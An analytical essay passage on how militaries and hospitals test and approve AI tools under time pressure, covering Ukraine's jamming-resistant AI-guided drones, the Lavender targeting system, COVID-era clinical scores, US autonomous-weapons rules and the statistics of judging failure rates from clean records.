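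It was also easier for Hill to admit error than it was for the Bureau. He had to abandon his own plan, but he could do so without looking foolish because Allied bombing had wrecked the German jamming stations, which were the reason for putting the guns in the hills. The Bureau had spent nearly twenty years on an exploder it considered one of its greatest assets, and Newport saw itself as the country's only real authority on torpedoes.

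Because Hill had taken personal responsibility for the move, he had as much reason as anyone in the Bureau to explain away bad news, and he did discount that poor first week. But he had expected the fighters to do worse at first, the guns were already improving, and he knew his superiors would judge him within weeks.

### Was the V-1 simply easier to learn from?

The V-1 flying bomb was largely an easier problem to correct for than the faulty American torpedo. The bombs flew straight, and about 100 a day came over in the first weeks, so London's defenders saw about as many in two weeks as American submarines fired torpedoes in all of 1942 (1,442). The submarines were also spread across an ocean, and a captain's full report had to wait until the end of the patrol. The remedy for the bombs was simpler too, because the radar and fuzes already existed and Air Marshal Roderic Hill only had to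 move the guns to where they worked best. That correction took weeks, but it relied on equipment that others had spent years developing.

This explains much of the delay over the magnetic exploder, whose failures were hard to recognize from a submarine, but not the delay over the other two faults. Newport could have tested for both before the war. Firing a few torpedoes through a fishing net exposed the depth error in a couple of days, and dropping warheads from a crane onto a steel plate reproduced the contact failure.

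Crews could remedy even the magnetic exploder problem simply by disabling the device, without understanding the fault. Tyrell Jacobs, the captain of the submarine Sargo, ordered this for his torpedoes on his first war patrol, in December 1941. According to the Naval Submarine League, he got into considerable difficulty for it. Nimitz gave the same order to his whole submarine force 18 months later.

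## How jamming pushed Ukraine toward self-guiding drones

The American torpedo's faults stayed the same until somebody corrected them, but Ukraine's drone crews have to keep adapting their drones because the Russian army keeps disrupting them, mostly by jamming. A jammer transmits radio noise that drowns out the signals between a drone and its pilot.

The typical weapon is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft with a camera and an explosive charge. Its pilot watches the camera feed through goggles and flies the drone into the target. An attack takes three to six people, according to *Defining Autonomy* (2026), by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies. They estimate that drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, put the share above 95% in September, as Thomas (2026)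 reported in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*.

### Why pilots lose the last stretch of flight

Jamming does the most harm at the end of an attack. Suppose a pilot sits 10 kilometres from a truck that carries a jammer as powerful as the pilot's own transmitter. A radio signal weakens with the square of distance, so the two signals are equally strong at the drone when it is halfway to the truck. At 100 metres from the truck, the jammer's signal is almost 10,000 times as strong as the pilot's (9,900/100, squared). The drone is also descending by then, so trees and hills get between it and the pilot, and the video can break up even without jamming.

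Losing the control link for the last two seconds of flight is enough to make a drone miss. In that time, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 55 metres, and a truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour moves about 22. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) recounts how Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who joined a Ukrainian FPV team in late 2024, found the drones so easy to jam that he left disillusioned six months later.

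Guidance software takes over for this last stretch. The pilot finds a target and marks it while the link still works. The software then tracks the marked object from one camera frame to the next and steers the drone towards it without commands from the pilot, so radio jamming doesn't affect the steering.

### A target someone chose, or one the software found

People use "AI targeting" to mean both steering to a target and choosing one. When a pilot marks a truck and the drone follows the marker to it, a person has already approved that particular target. Ukrainian forces also use "autonomous" loosely. Bondar found in 2025 that they often applied the word to any unmanned vehicle, and that Ukraine had no legal definition of autonomy.

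Recognition software also suggests what to attack. In December 2025 the German newspaper Bild described videos from the Azov corps of Ukraine's National Guard, in a report reposted by benborges.xyz (2025). The software drew green boxes around possible targets on the operator's screen and purple ones around targets it had already recognized. When the operator approved an attack, the box turned red.

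Longer-range drones leave more to the software. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026) gives the defence ministry's account of how they work. An operator flies the drone to a chosen square on the map. The onboard computer then finds the drone's position by comparing the ground with stored satellite images, looks for military equipment, marks a valid target and puts the drone into a dive. The ministry describes no step at which a person approves the target. According to a Financial Times report summarized by Internetua (2026), the operator does set limits before launch, and the software can recognize dozens of categories of military object.

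An operator who works this way approves an attack on any radar in a square of the map, rather than on a particular radar. The difference hardly matters if the square contains only one radar and nothing else, but if a road with civilian vans runs through it, the software selects which vehicle to hit, even though a person drew the square.

### From raw technology to routine use

Viktor Sakharchuk, who heads the guidance company Twist Robotics, dates the first large-scale use of AI-guided drones to March 2024. Interest had collapsed by June. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, he blames a company that sold cheap do-it-yourself kits without training. He says units set them up badly, saw them miss and concluded that guidance did not work. Sakharchuk has a reason to blame a cheaper rival, but soldiers also said they had paid for upgrades that performed poorly.

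Units were still unenthusiastic about AI targeting in 2025. Bohdan, a pilot in the 110th Mechanized Brigade, had tested it and called it "still raw, unfinished tech" that performed poorly when a vehicle was on rough ground. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in the National Guard's Khartiia brigade, said the software made errors around trees and misidentified shiny puddles as vehicles. He found it most useful against targets that were already on fire.

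Volkov had doubts about the software, but he also described to CEPA, a Washington think tank, a strike from about 20 kilometres away in which the lock on the target held while the video link kept failing. His operators double-checked the software's locks because they had seen it make mistakes.

AI-guided drones were rare at first. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly two million drones, so about one in 200 had the software. Axe dates large-scale use in short-range FPV drones to 2025. From spring 2026, longer-range "middle-strike" drones hit supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front. Ukraine says it made ten times as many AI-assisted strikes in 2026, according to Internetua's summary. The mood had changed too, and one enthusiast in a Radio Svoboda report (2026) says "you might not even see the target," but the AI detects it from a kilometre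 away.

The software was better suited to longer-range work. Lyuba Shipovich, who runs the volunteer organization Dignitas, said in 2025 that AI targeting did best against fixed, valuable targets 40 to 120 kilometres away, such as radars and jamming stations. Friendly troops are less likely to be near such targets. The convoys targeted in 2026 were moving, which suggests the software had improved against moving targets, the weakness Bohdan complained about, though nobody has published hit rates for those attacks.

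For guidance to a target that a person has chosen, the four dates are roughly these:

- **First demonstrated:** by 2023, when an engineer at Twist Robotics called AI-guided FPV drones "a poor man's Javelin", after the American anti-tank missile.
- **First used in earnest:** March 2024 by Sakharchuk's account, and probably earlier on a small scale. The government unveiled its own prototype of a drone that identifies targets three months later, according to DroneXL (2026).
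- **Used routinely:** during 2025 at short range, and from spring 2026 at longer range.
- **Allowed to act without approval of each attack:** no confirmed date. Ministry rules still prohibited fully autonomous operation in August 2026.

### How much did guidance improve the hit rate?

Bondar's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (CSIS, 2025) gives the best-known estimate, that autonomous navigation raises a drone's rate of successful attacks from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. The study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. The manufacturers had products to sell, and officials who had bought those products had a reason to rate them highly.

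Her related figures are only partly consistent. At a success rate of 10–20%, an army needs five to ten drones on average for each hit, and at 70–80% it needs fewer than two. This matches her finding that units could use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. But she also describes the improvement as three to four times, whereas going from 10–20% to 70–80% is about four to seven times. The figures are therefore best read as round estimates.

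Success is also defined fairly loosely here. Bondar writes that precision was "not very high" and that Ukrainian forces expected a strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than on an exact point. A near miss may wreck a fuel depot but leave a tank working. The success rate also depends on which drones are counted. If 100 drones take off, 60 reach the target area and 45 hit, the rate is 75% of those that arrived but only 45% of those launched.

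Units also choose when to use guidance. If they send guided drones against parked radars in open country and piloted ones against trucks in the woods, the guided drones will do better even if the software adds nothing. A fair test would randomly assign guided and piloted drones to similar targets, but few commanders would agree to that during a war.

Later evidence doesn't settle how large the gain is. In 2025 Max Makarchuk, head of AI at the government's defence technology programme, Brave1, said that the share of drones hitting their targets was constantly falling. He meant drones in general, so jamming of piloted drones could explain the fall without contradicting Bondar. The tenfold rise in AI-assisted strikes shows that units used the software more often, but doesn't measure how often it worked. Interceptor drones reach success rates "as high as 95%" with AI assistance, according to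 a caption in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (2026), but that is a best-case figure for a different job, shooting down other drones. Bondar's view that AI guidance raises hit rates is still plausible, because units kept adopting it and guidance that survives jamming must help when jamming is the main cause of misses.

### How feedback became an institution

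Interest collapsed in 2024 partly because field feedback failed. Units that bought a bad kit stopped buying. Sakharchuk concluded that nobody can deploy such a system without direct contact with its users, because its limits are not obvious without training. Groups like Dignitas were already talking constantly with soldiers while developing their tools.

Fedorov turned this informal contact into policy. He was minister for digital transformation when the government launched Brave1 in 2023 to connect developers with the armed forces and help fund their work. He became defence minister in early 2026. That March, the ministry set up an AI centre, as Military Times' *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare* reported, and Fedorov issued a policy on using battlefield data to train drone software. He had left the post by late September. By then, unlike Iron Dome in 2006, his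 project had offices, budgets and thousands of users, so it depended much less on one person keeping his job.

Developers train the drones' software on video from the front. The non-profit OCHI collects feeds from more than 15,000 drone crews, according to War Room (2025). Delta, Ukraine's battlefield software, combines drone video with civilian reports, satellite images and allied intelligence, some of it from the American targeting effort. Developers use small models and small datasets, which lets them retrain quickly when Russian forces adapt. Russian crews have, for example, painted zebra stripes on their vehicles to confuse software that learned to recognize ordinary camouflage.

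Ukraine's crews have pictures to back up their reports, unlike the American submariners of 1942. The developers who see those pictures want to fix the fault because they hope for another order.

### What the points measure

In 2024 Fedorov's digital ministry also introduced a scheme that rewards units for strikes they can prove with video. A unit uploads the video, officials check it, and the unit receives points that it can exchange for drones and other equipment in an online market that Brave1 runs. In 2025 units earned 40 points for destroying a tank and 6 for killing a soldier, and the government later doubled the 6 to 12. Successful units therefore get more equipment, and manufacturers can see which products those units choose.

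Units earn points for verified hits on listed targets, regardless of how many attempts they make. A unit that destroys ten trucks with 20 drones earns as much as one that needs 80, even though the second uses up its stock faster. The system also favours results that are easy to film. If a patrol turns back because it hears a drone overhead, the defenders may have succeeded, but they have no video of a hit.

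Mistaken strikes are the most serious omission. A reward for hits gives a crew no reason to upload video of a strike on a civilian van or its own side's truck. Software trained mainly on rewarded strikes would learn from many examples of correct targets and few of the errors its developers most need to study. The armed forces may investigate such cases separately, but the incentive makes them harder to find.

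Self-guided drones make the gap worse. When jamming cuts the link, the pilot loses video as well as control, so nobody sees the last seconds of the flight. The unit has to send a second drone to check the result, as Volkov's does after its strikes. That drone can show that a vehicle is burning, but it may not show whether it was the vehicle the pilot marked. It is least likely to help when the first drone has strayed and hit something nobody was watching.

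### The cable that keeps a person in control

Fibre-optic drones also avoid jamming, and they need no guidance software. Each drone unwinds a thin cable that carries the picture and the commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. Russia began using them in 2024 and relied on them to retake most of the ground it had lost in its Kursk region. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, said in 2025 that cables had proved far more effective than AI targeting, which often failed in unusual situations.

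Ukraine followed, and by September 2026 fibre-optic drones made up 70% of the drones the National Guard used, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*. These figures suggest that the National Guard's solution to jamming at short range was fibre-optic drones, although Axe writes that AI guidance "largely solved" the problem. Some National Guard units were also using automatic target detection, so the two methods evidently coexist.

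The cable weakens the case for delegating decisions to the drone, because it reduces the losses that come with human control while the pilot still makes every decision. The pilot also sees the target until impact, which makes errors easier to notice and strikes easier to record.

The cable, however, adds weight, can snag, and runs out long before it reaches the supply convoys that middle-strike drones attack. Each drone also still needs a pilot. Bondar found that Ukraine mainly wanted to get soldiers out of direct combat because it has far fewer of them than Russia. She reports that new operators can learn to use drones with autonomous features in as little as 30 minutes to a day. Jamming explains why Ukraine needed something better than radio control, but the shortage of people and the distance to the targets better explain why it chose software when a cable was available.

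### What Ukraine permits without an operator

UNITED24 Media reported in August 2026 that the ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stages of an interception. It added that Ukraine has no official policy on autonomous weapons. In October, soldiers told Radio Europa Liberă that people still decide whether to attack (*Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA*, 2026).

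It is hard to see how a longer-range drone could comply with the rule if it loses its link before finding a target. The rule may cover only interceptors, or officials may count the operator's choices before launch as human control. LB.ua (2026) reports that the Khartiia brigade's Bumblebee drones can pick out a specific target, lock onto it and strike with or without a pilot. This ability doesn't show that the brigade has permission to use them without a pilot.

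Interceptors raise the same difficulty. Russia launches large numbers of long-range Shahed drones at Ukrainian cities. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* describes a Ukrainian interceptor, the Octopus, designed to destroy them without a person approving each attack. Zavadska (2026), in *Ukraine Scales Up Autonomous Drones That Intercept Shaheds*, reports that another system automates 95% of the interception process and has worked in combat. That percentage doesn't show how much authority the system has, because the remaining 5% could include the decision to attack. In November 2025 Yuriy Myronenko, a deputy defence minister, told the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* that full automation of this kind did not yet exist, though Ukraine had "partly implemented it in some devices".

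The case for delegating is strongest in air defence. The Cipher Brief argues that requiring approval for every interception during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than letting a supervised system act under preset rules. A Shahed has nobody on board, and the sky over a city under attack usually holds few aircraft that an interceptor could hit by mistake. Vehicles on a road usually have people in them, and a drone searching for targets there could hit more of them by mistake.

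Ukraine may have gone further at least once. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone engineer, has said that ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions near Bakhmut in 2024 with no link to any operator and orders to attack whatever they saw. He said that drones sent afterwards showed the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. UNITED24 Media, a government-backed outlet, says this is the only evidence of soldiers dying in a fully automated attack, but it rests on one industry engineer's account of a single test.

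### Officials, soldiers and critics

Danylo Tsvok, who heads the ministry's AI centre, told the AP (2026) that the effort was about efficiency and "not about reaching 100% autonomy". Makarchuk had said in 2025 that developers were already planning for a front line with no connection between pilot and drone. Both statements can be true if commanders keep the choice of target and give up control of the flight, but that choice becomes harder to keep when drones have to find moving vehicles by themselves.

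Supporters also argue that a drone able to recognize a military vehicle is safer for civilians than artillery fired at a map coordinate. That is probably true where the software works, although unguided shells are a low standard for comparison. But Human Rights Watch objects in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that armed forces are adopting these systems faster than they can test them, and so are testing them in combat.

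On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Ukrainian investigators concluded from the wreckage that the drone had chosen its own target. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that they found an onboard computer with readable object-recognition software. The software shows that the drone could look for targets, but it is weaker proof that no person picked the petrol station. The investigators also belong to one side in the war. Specialists disagree about Russia's progress more generally. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded complete autonomy and that Russia has come closest, but later in the same paper they say Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

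Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, thinks that keeping a person in the loop offers little protection. He argues that operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine and gain nothing if they disagree with it and turn out to be right. Volkov's crews are a partial counterexample. They check the software because they have seen it mistake puddles for trucks, though they may check less as it makes fewer visible mistakes. Hoskins also expects countries facing an existential threat to use whatever they have, regardless of what the law requires.

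Some Ukrainian leaders are uneasy about military AI. Robert Brovdi, who commands the country's drone forces, has warned of losing control over it, according to 24 Kanal (2026). President Volodymyr Zelensky told the United Nations in September that AI might begin making life-and-death decisions in war as early as 2027, and called for slowing this down, as *Volodymyr Zelensky a déclaré à l'ONU que la guerre en Ukraine* (2026) reports. In 2025, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, had also named 2027, but as a deadline for Ukraine to reach that point first. UN members are still negotiating and have not agreed on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, so the main limit on Ukraine's drones is a ministry rule that the ministry can change.

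## How testing and approval change in an emergency

Before Ukraine's defence ministry lifts its rule against fully autonomous attacks, somebody will have to judge how often the drones would hit the wrong target. In peacetime, an armed force makes this kind of judgment slowly. It tests the tool, people who didn't build it review the results, and a senior official approves it. Organizations have less time in an emergency, so they run fewer tests, accept worse results, or use the tool first and check it afterwards. Some go ahead without that approval, as Israel's Iron Dome team did.

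### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a drone's guidance software works 300 times in a row. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be only about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so its owners can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. In general, after n independent uses without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% requires about 3,000 uses without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.01% requires about 30,000.

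A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n. A team with one failure in 300 uses can claim only that the failure rate is below 1.6%, and it needs about 470 uses in total, with no second failure, to get back to 1%. Developers with a deadline have a strong reason to exclude the failure by blaming it on operator error or bad weather. Newport's engineers discounted their torpedo net tests in much the same way.

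Clean records also mislead buyers who look only at the companies with the best results. If ten companies each run 300 trials of software that fails 1% of the time, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will record no failures. That company will look better than the rest, although its software is no more reliable.

The rule holds only if future uses resemble past ones. If all 300 flights took place by day, they don't show how the software performs at night. If one attack in ten came at night and the software failed in all of those, the overall failure rate would be at least 10% despite the perfect record. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) gives examples of how far conditions can shift. The best object-detection models that fit on small devices perform roughly 30% worse than their laboratory versions. US Marines got past an AI camera by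 disguising themselves as trees or hiding in cardboard boxes. An enemy will deliberately look for such weaknesses, so wartime conditions tend to move towards ones that nobody tested.

Updating a tool causes a similar problem. Strictly, the count of uses goes back to zero with every update, because nobody has yet used the new version. Developers can rerun their old tests to check whether known faults have come back, but those tests may not reveal new ones. Steckler describes a "seesaw effect", in which fixing one problem creates others. For instance, when researchers trained self-driving cars on crash data, the cars swerved so aggressively that they crashed more. Ukraine's developers often retrain their software to keep up with Russian countermeasures. If crews use each version 200 times before the next one arrives, even a perfect record supports only the claim that a given version fails less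 than 1.5% of the time.

### Lavender

Lavender is an Israeli system that marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants, according to people who used it. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in +972 Magazine in April 2024, after interviewing six Israeli intelligence officers. They said it scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. It learned the habits of known militants from surveillance data and was used to find other people with similar habits, such as changing phones often.

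Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023 killed about 1,200 people in Israel. According to Abraham's sources, the army then decided to pursue junior militants as well as commanders, which required far more names than analysts could produce by hand. Intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked, and judged about 90% of the markings correct. About two weeks into the war, the army gave officers broad permission to use Lavender's lists. At its peak, the system had marked 37,000 people.

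If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were wrongly marked. If staff checked 300 cases and found 30 errors, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 7% to 14%, or roughly 2,600 to 5,200 people. A larger sample would have narrowed that interval but not made the list any safer. The 3/n rule applies only to tests that find no failures, and this one found many. By the officers' account, the army approved the lists anyway.

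The true error rate could also have been higher than 10%. One of Abraham's sources said the number of people marked kept changing with the army's threshold for calling someone a Hamas operative. Lowering the threshold adds people with weaker evidence against them, so an error rate measured on one list doesn't apply to a longer one. If the checkers relied on the same intelligence as the software, they would also have repeated some of its mistakes, much as Newport's depth recorder gave the same wrong depth as the torpedo's faulty depth control.

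The sources said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each marked person before authorizing a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that pace, one officer could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. An officer could see in 20 seconds that the software had marked a woman, but would hardly have time to notice that it had confused two men with the same name. The sources also said that the army tracked many of these men to their homes and accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, deaths that an error rate for marked names does not count.

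The Israeli military denied most of this. In a statement to the Guardian, it said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful.

Part of the disagreement is about practice, since a written rule can require an independent examination while a tired officer spends only 20 seconds on it. But Abraham's sources also described a formal decision to let officers adopt the lists without checking the underlying data, which the army's account directly contradicts. The officers were anonymous, and outsiders haven't seen the sample. Still, all six described their own work in detail, and some of what they said reflected badly on them. Their account of what happened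 in late 2023 seems more credible than a general description of the rules.

In 2025 the Associated Press reported an Israeli intelligence officer's account of a mistake caught in such a review. Several people's files contained a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic, which the system had treated as incriminating, but it was a list of about 1,000 school pupils taking exams. The officer caught the mistake but worried that younger colleagues under pressure to find targets might not. The military repeated that analysts examine targets independently, together with senior officers. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that an Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead by May, when Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths. The military disputed the figures. They can't measure Lavender's accuracy, since many people died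 in strikes aimed at someone else, but they do show that an error rate for names would leave out most of the harm.

Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, argues that armed forces should agree in advance on how to treat AI recommendations at different levels of confidence. A high score might permit immediate action, a middling one would require human review, and a low one would require more intelligence. Each recommendation would also carry a record of the software version, the threshold and the evidence behind it. This record seems more useful than the confidence levels, because investigators could use it to work out error rates for each version and threshold. The confidence levels depend on the scores being accurate, which someone would still have to test.

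### Hospitals in the first months of COVID-19

Hospitals faced a milder form of the same choice in the spring of 2020, when they expected to run short of intensive-care beds and wanted warning of which patients were about to get worse. Many already had a tool for this, the Epic Deterioration Index, made by the company that supplies many American hospitals with their electronic records. It combined vital signs, laboratory results and other data into a score from 0 to 100. Epic had developed it on data from patients treated before the pandemic. That April, Casey Ross reported in STAT that dozens of hospitals were using it on COVID-19 patients before anyone knew how well it worked for them.

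Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the index on 392 hospital stays for COVID-19. The patient died or needed intensive care or a ventilator in 103 of them. The index scored a patient who deteriorated higher than one who didn't 79% of the time. At a high threshold, it flagged 14% of the patients, about 55 people, and some 40 of them deteriorated. It missed about 60 others who also deteriorated. A flag was therefore worth acting on, but a doctor who was reassured by the absence of one would often have been wrong.

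The hospitals' haste was easier to defend than the army's, because the index was only advisory and staff could look at the patient. But a hospital admitting ten COVID-19 patients a day could have run the check on 392 patients in under six weeks, by recording the index's scores without showing them to staff.

Researchers were also building new models very quickly, and most of the work was poor. Laure Wynants and colleagues kept a running review in the BMJ of models that diagnosed COVID-19 or predicted its course. One update covered 232 models and found only two promising enough for further validation. By the final update in 2022, the review included 606 models that predicted who would fall ill or how patients would fare. The researchers rated 29 at low risk of bias, meaning that the study's design was unlikely to have exaggerated the model's performance. Michael Roberts and colleagues (2021)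 started with 2,212 studies of machine learning on chest X-rays and CT scans, examined 62 in detail, and found none of potential clinical use.

Several teams made the basic error of comparing X-rays of adults with COVID-19 against a public collection of X-rays from children aged one to five. A model could score well just by telling adults from children. A badly designed study doesn't prove that its model is useless, though, and most of these models were probably never used on hospital wards.

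Validation has since improved, but unevenly. After criticism of its separate sepsis model, Epic began advising hospitals in 2022 to train that model on their own patients' data before using it. In 2024, Gary Collins and colleagues published TRIPOD+AI, a checklist of what studies of such models should report. US rules that took effect in 2025 required suppliers of certified health record software to disclose how they had developed and tested their predictive tools, but in December the government proposed dropping much of that requirement. Paige Nong and colleagues found that 65% of US hospitals in a 2023 survey used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had checked a model for bias.

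In a larger comparison in 2024, Dana Edelson and colleagues tested six early-warning scores on more than 360,000 hospital stays at seven hospitals. A newer machine-learning model performed best. Epic's index came fifth, behind a simple points system that a nurse can work out by hand. No hospital could have known this in April 2020, but several could have compared the index with the points system on their own patients within weeks.

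### What American rules require of weapons

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which Ash Carter issued in 2012 as deputy defence secretary, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The current text, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, dates from January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and test them again after changes to the system.

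The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Three of the department's most senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development starts and again before it enters service. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who oversaw the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system."

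Several kinds of weapon can skip the senior review, though not the testing:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. A drone that steers itself into a truck its pilot has marked would fall into this group.
- Supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against sudden or massed attacks. The USS Stark's Phalanx would qualify, and so would a Patriot air-defence battery. The 2023 text extended this to the defence of some uncrewed vehicles.
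- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as a jammer.

A drone that flies to a designated area and attacks whatever radar it finds there would probably need the review, but the deputy defence secretary can waive it in cases of "urgent military need". According to DefenseScoop, officials have revealed little about which weapons have gone through the process, so it is hard to know how strictly the department applies these rules.

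The directive's largest gap may be its definition of a weapon. A program that lists suspects for officers to approve doesn't fire anything, so an American equivalent of Lavender could probably avoid the review, even if the officers spent 20 seconds on each name. Bondar and Mande of CSIS want the definition to cover the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as well as the drone or missile that carries out the strike. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* proposes a smaller change, mainly tighter definitions, because people use the existing categories interchangeably. Human Rights Watch (2023) considers the whole directive an inadequate response to these weapons' ethical and legal problems.

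Directive 3000.09 is under revision. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum instructing national security agencies to adopt AI faster. It also revoked some Biden administration restrictions, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* explains. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required it to review the text every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, which would leave the 2023 text in force.

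A written rule also needs people to follow it and people to check that it is followed. In October 2026, a congressional watchdog reported on Pentagon AI projects, including weapons for recognizing targets and seeing through camouflage. Officials said such projects don't always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines, according to Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

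### Speed, and the people who check

The services run most trials of their own weapons, while the Pentagon's independent office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the test plans for major programmes and reports the results to Congress. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

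Hegseth's case for speed is strongest for defences against drones. Cheap drones already threaten American bases, and a unit that can't stop them may lose people while a better system is still in trials. In October he issued a directive to speed up purchases of counter-drone systems. A spokesperson for the team leading this work said it would not tolerate "a slow-moving bureaucracy" while the danger was growing quickly (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Waiting for a war to speed up the process could also be too late. Steckler expects a total war to remove most of the bureaucratic obstacles, but thinks factories, training and doctrine would still take time to change.

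Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, wants faster adoption but argues against gutting the test system. He would spend more on test sites and on teams that play the enemy, and he thinks soldiers' trust will decide how widely they use AI. He seems right about trust, since American submariners never went back to the magnetic exploder even after the Bureau of Ordnance improved it. Cutting the independent office may remove some delay, but it also leaves each service closer to judging its own weapons, as Newport did.

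Kreps also warns that operators get less training when a tool reaches them sooner. She notes that India put Akashteer, an AI-assisted air-defence network, into service in 2024 before it had fully settled the procedures for using it. Crews who have rehearsed only with good data and working radios may not know what to do when an enemy interferes with both.

In a letter to the Pentagon in June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and whether 90 days was long enough to study the risks. He also worried that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded system into causing an incident in an allied country, so that the country would restrict American use of its bases or airspace.

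Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system makes a lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule, and defensive systems that must react instantly would be exempt. The group accepts that autonomy has advantages, especially where jamming cuts off communications, but argues that those are also the conditions in which the software is most likely to err and nobody can stop it.

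Five seconds would give a person a chance to stop an obvious mistake, but it wouldn't ensure that anyone used the time well. The officers who described Lavender reportedly had 20 seconds. The group's other proposal, which looks more valuable, would require a company to document its training data, its tests and its system's known failures before winning a contract. A buyer could then see whether anyone had tested the software where the army plans to use it. The group gives the example of a model trained on aerial images of Houston, which would do badly over Russia or Germany.

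The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a different minimum in June. Its version of the annual defence bill would write the directive's review process and its phrase about human judgment into law. Systems would have to let operators supervise and stop them, and keep records of how they selected targets. The bill would also create a database of failures and near misses, and ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, which would rule out an American version of the fully automatic Perimeter. Liang notes that the committee gave the test office the job of ensuring such systems work against adaptive enemies the same year the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's budget.

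The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon. A later text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, includes sections on regional test hubs, a repository for test data and an alternative testing route for selected programmes. These measures could speed up testing without weakening it, provided someone independent still reads the results.

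### Acne in Utah

A tool can be put into use immediately if its authority is limited at first, as in a Utah pilot. Since 5 October 2026, the state has allowed an AI system from Nolla Health to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes the pilot's stages. By the 3/n rule, a stage with n prescriptions and no errors could show, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 3/n.

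| Stage | What a doctor does | Upper limit on the error rate if no errors turn up |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it | 3% |
| Up to the 500th patient | Reviews each prescription afterwards | 0.6%, counting all 500 |
| After that | Checks a sample every week | Falls slowly as checked cases add up |

Even a perfect record over the first 500 patients would be consistent with up to 60 errors in the next 10,000 prescriptions. That may be acceptable for acne creams, since most errors would mean a sore face or a treatment that doesn't work. The record would be much weaker evidence against rare, serious harm. If one patient in 1,000 had a dangerous reaction, there would be about a 61% chance of seeing none among the first 500. A doctor reading the prescription might not learn of a reaction that came weeks later. A doctor who has approved 80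 good prescriptions in a row may also read the next one less carefully.

The weekly checks can catch a sudden, large rise in errors but are poor at catching a small one. Suppose the system writes 500 prescriptions a week and a doctor looks at 20 of them. If the error rate jumped to 5%, the doctor would have a 64% chance of seeing at least one error in the first week and an 87% chance within two weeks. At a 1% error rate, the chance in any week would be only 18%, even though five patients a week would get the wrong prescription.

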